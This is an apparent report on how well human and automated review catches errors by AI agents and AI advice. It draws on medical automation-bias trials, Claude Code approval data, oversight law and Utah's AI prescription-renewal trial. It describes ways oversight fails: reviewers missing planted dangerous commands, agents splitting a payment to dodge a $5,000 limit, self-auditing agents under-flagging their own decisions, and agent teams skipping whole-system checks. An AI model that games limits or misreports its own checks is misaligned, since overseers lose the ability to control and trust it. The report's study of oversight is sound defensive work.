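The National Law Review article on keeping lawyers "at the helm" sorts legal work into green, yellow and red tasks. Agents may do green tasks alone, such as sorting new enquiries, organising documents and basic scheduling. For yellow tasks, including research memos and demand letters, the agent proposes and a lawyer decides. Agents may not act on their own in red tasks, such as final settlement negotiations and court appearances. The article comes from Filevine, a legal software vendor that benefits if firms feel safe using agents.

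Its best idea is a rule that no agent may email a client, an opposing lawyer or a court without a "human release click". The rule would have given a lawyer the chance to stop both the request for two more weeks and the engagement letter to the injured man.

The colours are less reliable. "Basic scheduling" is green, although it would include the calendar change in the discovery example. IMDA overlooks the same problem when it uses rescheduling a meeting as its example of an easily reversed action.

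### Placing the reviews for a bookkeeping agent

Suppose an accounting firm uses an agent to pay its clients' suppliers, and the agent makes 400 payments a day. Spending 30 seconds approving each one would take 3.3 hours a day. The firm could get better protection in less time by reviewing at different points in the workflow. The quantities below are invented but plausible.

| Step | Review | Why there | Minutes a day |
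|---|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices to orders | Escalation when the amount, supplier or order doesn't match (15 cases) | No money has moved, and a fixed rule can spot the problem | 30 |
| Adding a supplier or changing bank details | Approval before action, after phoning a number already on file (10 cases) | One wrong account number can redirect every later payment | 50 |
| Paying more than $5,000 | Approval before action (20 cases) | The possible loss is large and the cases are few | 40 |
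| Paying smaller amounts | Batch approval, then a hold until the next morning (380 cases) | Each loss is small, and the delay leaves time to cancel | 10 |
| Recording payments in the accounts | Random sample of 5% after the action (20 cases) | A bookkeeper can correct an entry until someone relies on it | 20 |

The total is two and a half hours, a third of it spent on ten changes of bank details. A fraudster who persuades the agent to accept a new account number may collect several payments before the real supplier complains, and the money may never come back. A reviewer who saw only the later payment requests would see a familiar supplier and a normal amount.

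Firms should back up these reviews with limits on what the agent is permitted to do, much as trading firms cap automated orders. IMDA's framework describes how Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, does this for payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total, and secure hardware blocks anything beyond that. The agent never receives the employees' bank details. The accounting firm could similarly let its agent pay "supplier 214" without seeing or changing the account number.

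The $5,000 limit needs to be paired with a weekly limit for each supplier. An agent that cannot pay a $9,000 invoice might split it into two payments of $4,500 just to finish the task. Each payment would be under the $5,000 limit, but the weekly limit would catch the split.

Individual approval makes little sense for most small payments. If the agent pays a regular supplier's $300 invoice twice, the supplier will usually give a credit, so the loss may be only 20 minutes of someone's time. At $60 an hour that is $20, less than half the $42 loss at which a 30-second check becomes worthwhile. The overnight hold does almost no harm, because supplier invoices are rarely due within hours.

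Sampling suits the accounting entries because they are easy to correct. If the firm checks 20 entries a day, it covers 400 of the 8,000 entries in a month. If it finds no errors, up to about 0.75% of the entries, or 60, could still be wrong. That is acceptable in a working ledger but not in a tax return, so an accountant should review the accounts before anyone files a return based on them. A separate program should also compare the ledger with the bank statement every day. The bookkeeping agent is a poor choice for this check because, in the triage simulation, an agent that audited its own decisions flagged fewer than 1% of them, while a separate auditor flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the rule it was checking.

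The firm shouldn't start with this arrangement. IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually, and Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals also moves through stages of human review. For the first month, a person could approve every payment and accept the 3.3 hours this takes. Even if the agent made its first day's 250 payments without error, that day would not have tested it on a month-end rush, a new client or a software update.

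The firm would also need to test its reviewers, since the plan depends on how many errors they catch. It could plant false changes of bank details among the real ones and block any payments that would result. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer catches at least 90% of the false changes, the firm would have to plant 29 and see the reviewer reject every one.

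## Does a required human review catch errors?

Researchers test human review by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. Since 2025, several teams have done this with doctors, but lawyers have been studied less. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports that courts have told lawyers to review AI-assisted filings carefully after more than 1,500 cases involving hallucinations, but that research barely describes how often legal tools fail, how badly, or how easily a reader can tell. Most of the evidence therefore comes from medicine and programming.

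### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test, a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six. Graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9% and doctors with flawed advice 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

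That average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because it includes the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Also, only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, only that it wasn't enough. Lack of time is also a weak explanation, since the doctors had more than twelve minutes per case.

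Experience seems to protect people only partly from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The radiologists came to trust the product heavily after only ten correct suggestions, which supports Roberts's warning about lawyers who check less because a tool has worked well for them.

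One large experiment, however, suggests that doctors can resist wrong AI advice. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on the final answers of 153 primary care doctors who were shown photographs of skin conditions. Lead author Orson Xu explains in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it. But without AI, these doctors named the right condition first only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice therefore had few correct answers to change, which makes the result weaker evidence of resistance than it seems.

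A trial of AI-assisted lung pathology has a similar problem. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), by the tool's developers, reports that accuracy dropped after AI advice in only 32 observations, or 0.6% of the total. The total includes the many observations in which the AI was right, so a tool that is rarely wrong will have a low percentage even if its users accept everything it suggests.

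Reviewers can also see the facts correctly and still defer to the AI on what to do about them. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes trainees in breast imaging who first put each scan into a standard risk category and then decided what should happen to the patient. When the AI's estimate was wrong but the trainee chose the right category, the trainee still changed the treatment plan to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. This result is worrying for anyone who approves an agent's actions, because approval comes at the second stage, when the reviewer decides what to do.

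Doctors can still do better with AI than without it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI system's answer. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But they also abandoned 23 right answers after seeing the AI's, which suggests they were unreliable at checking its work.

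### Whether explanations help

The FDA's fourth criterion for decision support software is based on the assumption that doctors can independently review a recommendation if they can see the basis for it. The evidence for this is mixed. The University of Michigan reported that, in a randomised study led by Sarah Jabbour, clinicians failed to catch bad AI advice even when they could see an explanation of the model's logic.

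The form of the explanation appears to matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with working without AI. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses barely helped, and when the first item was wrong, radiologists chose it in 63% to 80% of cases. When GPT-4 gave a single diagnosis without an explanation, they followed wrong advice 25% to 31% of the time.

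The list resembles the way doctors are trained to think, which may be why it was so persuasive. The step-by-step format's advantage is less certain than the headline result suggests, because the model was right more often in that format (80% of cases, against 75% for the bare diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis on the list). Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after adjusting for this, but the advantage was no longer significant among cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format.

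Citations are the kind of explanation lawyers know best, and Chanda and colleagues found that they can either help or mislead a reviewer. Each doctor judged whether the AI system's sources supported its answer. When the AI was wrong and a doctor had started with the right answer, the doctor kept it in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the errors that came with convincing sources may have been harder to spot. Still, a lawyer who opens a cited case and finds a paragraph that looks right is in much the same position as the doctors who saw a supporting source.

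### How people approve an agent's actions

The best data on approvals come from Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs software. Until August 2026, its default settings required user approval for each action. Users approved 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93% but describes the full story as more complicated.

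Anthropic research from February 2026, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that experienced users give the agent more freedom. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often. They stopped the agent in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), compared with 5% for new users, according to jc-aiwiki's summary. Experienced users may therefore be watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, instead of approving every step. Anthropic adds that part of the change may come from users choosing settings that give the agent more independence as they learn what it can do. The figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

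A careful reviewer could approve 97% of an agent's requests, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of which are bad, and two reviewers each check all of them and reject 30. Both have a 97% approval rate, but one could have caught all 20 bad requests while the other caught none.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests rejected (of 20) | 18 | 1 |
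| Harmless requests rejected (of 980) | 12 | 29 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Only someone who already knows which requests are bad can tell a careful reviewer, who stops nearly everything that matters, from one who rejects requests more or less at random. For the same reason, Utah's figures on how often doctors agreed with AI prescription renewals don't show how well those doctors caught errors.

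The share of plans that users reject is also hard to interpret. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that people read plans more closely than single commands, but a user can also reject a good plan because they have thought of one they like better.

Anthropic also measured the catch rate in a study of 1,053 paid testers. It gave them a coding task without telling them which behaviour it was watching. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

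This result may overstate how often reviewers miss dangerous commands, because the testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing human approvals with an automated check. But even if professionals working on their own clients' files caught four times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would still miss nearly half.

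People without a software background did better in the simulated working day in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, but those who decided on each action individually still allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. Some of these approvals were probably reasonable. For example, 88% of participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Letting it read private messages, which 35% did, is harder to call reasonable.

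Reviewers may also not realize they have missed an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people were given programming tasks and an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes wrong in a way that passed the available checks. Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the silent ones, and felt highly confident when they did, because they had run general checks that could not have exposed the defect. Similarly, an accountant might confirm that a tax return adds up without asking whether the client was entitled to a deduction.

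A better interface does not necessarily make human review more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that when researchers redesigned how an agent presents its work so that it stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

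*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies that let public bodies use algorithms as long as a person oversees them. Drawing on earlier evidence of this kind, Green argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and get little help from explanations.

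Green argues that a required review is worse than a waste of money, because it legitimises systems that nobody should be using. An agency can answer doubts about a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame, although the agency chose the system and the vendor built it.

The argument also applies to private firms. A company can reassure its clients, perhaps truthfully, that "a qualified person approves every payment" without telling them how many bad payments that person stops. If the person stops one in seven, as with Anthropic's testers, the promise mainly helps the company sell its service.

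Green would still allow people a role in these decisions, but he wants an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then get a chance to object.

### When review does work

Defenders of human review can reply that many of these studies test bad arrangements for review, and that people do much better in good ones. Their most persuasive evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

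These staff had information from outside the software, including what the caller had told them and the family's records. Doctors who see a patient in person also have information of their own. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. Researchers could not tell the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's reports from those of doctors who had not. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the reports, but it doesn't prove that they would have caught an error.

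Independent information can also come from other software. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six cases, again with serious errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points, and the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy information.

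An easier way to protect independence is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, when doctors saw the AI's answer before recording their own, a larger share of them were right only when the AI was right. The increase was largest, at 19 points, when a language model explained the answer. The order made no clear difference to overall accuracy, so having reviewers record their view first is a sensible precaution rather than a proven remedy. In the discovery example, a lawyer could work out the deadline from the court rules before looking at the date the agent had entered.

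*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) found that giving people longer to decide made them less likely to stick with an AI's suggestion. But the doctors in Pakistan had plenty of time and still followed bad advice, so a longer review seems to help little unless the reviewer has something to check the advice against.

There is less evidence on the effect of having authority to refuse. The Allegheny staff could override the score and did, while the breast-imaging trainees deferred on treatment even when they had read the scan correctly. Trainees may feel less entitled to disagree, but neither study separated the effect of authority from that of experience. A bookkeeper who must explain every rejected payment to an annoyed manager will probably reject fewer, whatever the written policy allows.

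Planted errors can improve review as well as measure it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images for a target and found that they missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything give up too early. In later experiments with simulated airport baggage, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback kept performance up during long stretches when targets were rare. Airports use a version of this when they project fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags.

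This matters more as agents improve. Reviewing an agent that gets one payment in 200 wrong is monotonous, like screening baggage, so the share of errors the reviewer catches (*d* in the earlier arithmetic) may fall as the error rate *p* falls. Planted errors keep the apparent error rate high enough to hold the reviewer's attention.

The reply rebuts the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. It is a weaker answer to Green's charge that oversight requirements provide false comfort, because merely requiring professional review guarantees none of these conditions. Green seems right that those who rely on a reviewer should have to show that the review works, and a firm can do so by planting a few dozen errors and checking how many the reviewer catches.

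### How the law tells real review from nominal review

The best-known example of a review that was mostly a formality comes from the American insurer Cigna. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna used simple software called PxDx to compare the procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which it would pay. When they didn't match, company doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

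Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. The company said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that didn't use AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that it denied nobody care because the review took place after treatment. The review didn't prevent treatment, but a patient whose claim is denied afterward still gets the bill. If the decision requires only matching two codes, a doctor's signature adds only the appearance of medical judgment. Such a review is nominal, meaning that it takes place on paper but could not realistically change the result.

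California has since addressed this kind of case in Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025. The law bars health insurers' AI systems and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that determination, after "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Most review requirements don't specify what the reviewer has to look at, as this law does. It sets no minimum review time, but an insurer would find it hard to defend a 1.2-second review as having considered the patient's clinical history.

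The ban covers denials, delays and modifications, which suggests that software may still approve a request. Reserving these three decisions for humans is sensible, since a wrong refusal is more likely to harm a patient than a wrong approval.

Under European law, whether a decision counts as automated can depend on how much the automated result influences the outcome. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. After a bank turned down a loan applicant, the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score predicting whether the applicant would repay, and that the bank had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender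 "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

The court was asking which step decided the applicant's outcome, and a very high rate of agreement between the bank and the score is evidence of that even if every bank employee is careful. The same rate is weak evidence about how well staff review the score, as the approval-rate table shows, because a bank might follow a score nearly every time after checking it and finding it good. By the court's reasoning, if a firm's staff accept almost everything an agent recommends about people's credit or insurance, the recommendation could count as the decision. The judgment doesn't say how much human involvement would avoid this.

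Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. European data protection authorities gave a fuller description in their 2018 guidelines on the GDPR, under which the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

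British rules mostly don't require a human decision-maker. A company may let software make many significant decisions alone if it informs the people affected and lets them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The limits are tighter when a decision relies on sensitive information such as health data. A company can avoid these safeguards by claiming meaningful human involvement, so it has a reason to describe a quick click as a review.

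The tests in these laws depend on what the reviewer saw, whether the reviewer could change the result, and how much the machine's output determined it, but not on how many errors the reviewer catches. A conscientious physician could satisfy California's statute in every case and still follow wrong AI advice as often as the doctors in Pakistan did.

### Can a second AI system do the checking?

A second AI system is the obvious alternative to human reviewers who miss so much. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The check blocked 800 commands that people had approved, while people stopped only six that the check had let through. Together they would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

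That comparison makes the software look somewhat better than it is. Anthropic designed the check to recognise actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. An ordinary professional error, such as paying the right amount to a supplier with a similar name to the correct one, looks nothing like a destructive command. The published results also omit how often the check blocked harmless commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems.

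A good automated check can also fail when it passes a case to a person. In one version of the simulated working day, an AI model screened the agent's actions and sent 10 of the 18 to a person, including all seven that went beyond the task. To participants, the requests looked like ordinary questions, and they approved 46% of those seven.

A second system adds little unless it makes different mistakes from the first. If a model's work is checked by the same model or a copy of it, the checker may misread the same ambiguous email in the same way. This is probably one reason the traffic lights in the trial by Qazi and colleagues drew on three models from different families. The accounting firm's daily comparison with the bank statement is more independent, because it uses evidence the agent did not produce. Under SB 574, a California lawyer must still verify court citations personally, even if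 a second model has checked them.

Adding more AI reviewers can make matters worse if none of them is responsible for the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine, including a project manager. In the main test, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose how to balance the two. With the three models that showed the largest gaps, the share of sepsis cases caught was 35 to 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. With two other models, the gaps were only 1 and 5 points.

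The agents in teams mostly did the parts they were assigned. They were less likely than single agents to run the finished software on real data, and so less likely to notice that it was missing patients. Those that did notice were also less likely to fix the problem. Statistically, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task. The link was much weaker in a second test, in which the agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation.

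Peer review did not reliably help. The researchers tried giving each agent its own reviewer, having the agents review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also told the reviewers to look specifically for safety problems in the whole system. None of these arrangements brought the teams back to the single agent's standard. Each reviewer saw a module that met its specification, and the failure appeared only when the modules ran together.

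In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down what the finished system had to achieve, and one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change anyone's work. The experiments used only Claude models and treated the single agent's choice as the standard, even though no choice could meet both goals. But a firm that uses several agents on one matter can use the same design. In the discovery example, one agent could check each response for accuracy, another could check the notice to the court, and both could approve their documents on the day the firm missed its deadline. Somebody would have to be responsible for the deadline, with access to the other side's emails and the power to stop the others' work.

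## What has Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals shown?

Much of the research on human review uses practice cases, where missed errors harm no one. In Utah, real patients have been requesting prescription renewals through an AI system since January 2026. The system, built by the health technology company Doctronic, questions each patient and decides whether a renewal is appropriate. For now, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes out. Under the state's plan, the system will eventually send prescriptions to pharmacies without a doctor's prior approval.

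### How Utah made it legal

Only licensed professionals may prescribe, so software that renewed a prescription on its own would normally break Utah's licensing law. In 2024 the state legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements, in which the state waives particular rules for one company for a limited time and collects data on what happens. The terms for Doctronic are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title.

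Under the agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules, including the ban on unlicensed practice, as long as Doctronic follows the agreed procedure. The software itself doesn't receive a licence. The division also promises not to discipline a professional whose only part in a renewal is "being the named prescriber". A renewal may therefore name a doctor who relied on the system and never dealt with the patient. Patients can still sue if they are harmed, and federal law still applies in full.

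The waiver lasts 12 months from signing, and the state can extend it once by up to 12 more. Without an extension, it would have ended in October 2026, and it is unclear whether the state granted one.

### From the chatbot to the pharmacy

Suppose a woman has taken lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, for three years and has no refills left. The agreement sets out these steps:

1. She opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside verification company.
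2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches her name.
3. The system checks Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy records. If a newer prescription has a different dose or schedule, a Utah-licensed doctor takes over.
4. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, how well it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
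5. The system either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.
6. The renewal goes to the pharmacy she chooses, marked as coming from an AI system.

The patient can ask for a human doctor at any point, and a pharmacist with doubts can refer the renewal to a Doctronic doctor. The system may not start a new drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

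Most of the system's information comes from the patient and her pharmacy records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what pharmacy records leave out, including kidney tests, blood pressure readings and notes from hospital stays. If the woman's kidneys have begun to fail and she doesn't mention it, the system may have no way to detect it. Her regular doctor might know about the problem but may never hear about the renewal (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026).

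### Which drugs it can renew

The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamin E and melatonin to antidepressants, steroids and blood thinners. It leaves out controlled substances, such as opioids and stimulants. According to the state's AI office, the list also excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

That last exclusion was incomplete. In the same May memorandum, the office proposed that Doctronic have current laboratory results on file before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It wanted a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, which lowers blood pressure by making the body shed water. It also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

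Before the launch, doctors and pharmacists reviewed the drug list for the state and had several drugs removed, but flecainide stayed on. The office proposed removing it after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns. By July the state had removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The medical board complained mainly that nobody had consulted it before the launch, and the flecainide change suggests that doing so would have helped.

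The office also considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical records. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or else accept a free video appointment, but let them decline both. One reason was that the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most, which is hard to reconcile with the laboratory tests the office proposed in the same document. A better reason was that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude some of the people who most need an easier way to renew.

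### The three phases

News reports disagree about how doctors' review will shrink over time. The agreement itself is fairly clear:

| Phase | Which cases | What doctors review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients | Every renewal decision | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision | Afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals, plus the escalated cases as a group | Monthly for the sample, quarterly for escalated cases |

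The agreement defines phase one by number of patients and has doctors review every phase two decision. Two published accounts describe these terms differently. The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) describes phase one as the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* describes it as 250 refills in total and says Doctronic checks only 10% of cases in phase two.

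The difference is large because the agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes. Counting 250 prescriptions in each class would mean 2,250 reviews before phase two, while counting 250 patients overall could leave some classes almost untested, including the drugs that worry doctors most. Only five of the 192 drugs are in the class for preventing blood clots, so if requests were spread evenly across the list, six or seven of the 250 patients would be taking one of them. Real requests won't be spread evenly, but the agreement sets no minimum for any class.

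Although Doctronic must report how often doctors agree with its system, the agreement also sets no rate below which the trial would stop or stay in phase one. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter from the Utah Department of Commerce to the medical board, state officials wrote that "consistent safety" had to come first, but they did not define it.

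Phase two had not begun by August 2026, when doctors were still approving every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It is unclear whether it has begun since. If the state was following the count in the agreement, fewer than 250 patients had completed the process in seven months, which would make the trial very small. Otherwise, the state must have been more cautious than the agreement required and kept doctors approving renewals for longer.

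### The first five months

Utah has published results from the trial's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab work. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 9%. A second doctor then reviewed that 9%, and at least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate in 97% of all the recommended renewals. Doctors agreed with 69% of the system's referrals and called the other 31% overly cautious.

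The published accounts give no sample size, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The table applies the percentages to an imaginary 1,000 requests:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| System recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but the second thought renewal was appropriate | 43 |
| Neither doctor thought the system had shown that renewal was appropriate | 22 |
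| System passed the case on, and the doctor agreed | 193 |
| System passed the case on, and the doctor thought this overly cautious | 87 |

The 91% figure is more informative than the 97%. Second doctors read only the cases in which the first had asked for more information, so their review could only raise the agreement rate. If they had also read the 655 renewals that the first doctors approved, they would probably have questioned some of those.

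All of the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the company hopes to show that their approval is unnecessary. That doesn't make their judgments dishonest, and they requested more information 9% of the time, which suggests they weren't simply approving everything. The state has since started an independent review.

In a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations that Doctronic reported before the trial, the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Company scientists wrote the study, and nobody had independently reviewed it by July 2026. That figure and the trial's 91% measure different tasks, so the difference doesn't show that the system got worse. The study compared the system's diagnosis and treatment with a clinician's for a new complaint. In a renewal, somebody has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the question is whether anything has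 changed since.

The 99.2% agreement on treatment is also a generous measure. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the same cases, so in many of them the two disagreed about what was wrong but still chose matching treatment. This is plausible for minor illnesses, since a cold and a mild throat infection may both be treated with rest and painkillers. But such agreement is weak evidence that the system can judge whether someone should stay on a blood thinner for another 90 days.

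### What agreement says about safety

Agreement does rule out some kinds of failure. If the system had often recommended renewals despite obvious drug interactions, a doctor reading its notes should have objected to more than 9% of them. The errors doctors reported also tended to be on the side of caution. As of about April, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the disagreements reported by then as posing no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

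The biggest gap in this evidence is that the doctors may miss the same problems as the system, because they judged each renewal based on the information the AI had gathered. If the woman taking lisinopril forgot to mention her kidney problem, the system would recommend renewal, the doctor would probably agree, and the case would count as a success. Alan Smith, who chairs the Utah Medical Board, warned at its May meeting that patients may leave out part of their medical history, intentionally or not (Utah Medical Board minutes, 2026).

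Doctors who see an AI recommendation first may also accept it, as the doctors in Pakistan did. Nobody has reported planting errors in the Utah trial to measure how often this happens.

Detecting rare harms would take far more cases. Even if 250 renewals produced no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1.2%, and phase one has no more than 250 patients. A renewal can also cause harm slowly, through a dose that is no longer right, and the patient may never connect the harm with the chatbot.

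A better test would give independent doctors the patients' full medical records and have them decide on each renewal without seeing the system's answer. Researchers could then follow the patients for several months and count hospital visits, missed doses and drugs that should have been stopped. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board in June that agreement rates do not "standing alone" establish safety. It asked for evidence on whether the system misses clinically significant problems or wrongly approves or denies renewals.

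The system may also change before doctors scale back their review. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to the cases where it was overly cautious. If it approved all 87 of those cases in the table, the share of requests renewed without escalation would rise from 72% to about 81%. But a looser setting would also let through some cases that doctors currently want to see, and the five-month results come from the stricter setting. The AI office wrote that it wasn't "rushing" to reduce the system's caution.

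### The dispute over suspending the trial

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing, asked on April 20 for the trial to be "immediately suspended". Eleven of its 14 members signed the request. They said they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also said that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", and warned that without reassessment patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

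State officials refused the next day. They wrote that a doctor was reviewing every refill, so the trial was already "operating safely at the standard of care". They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting. The board met in public in May and ratified the letter unanimously. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

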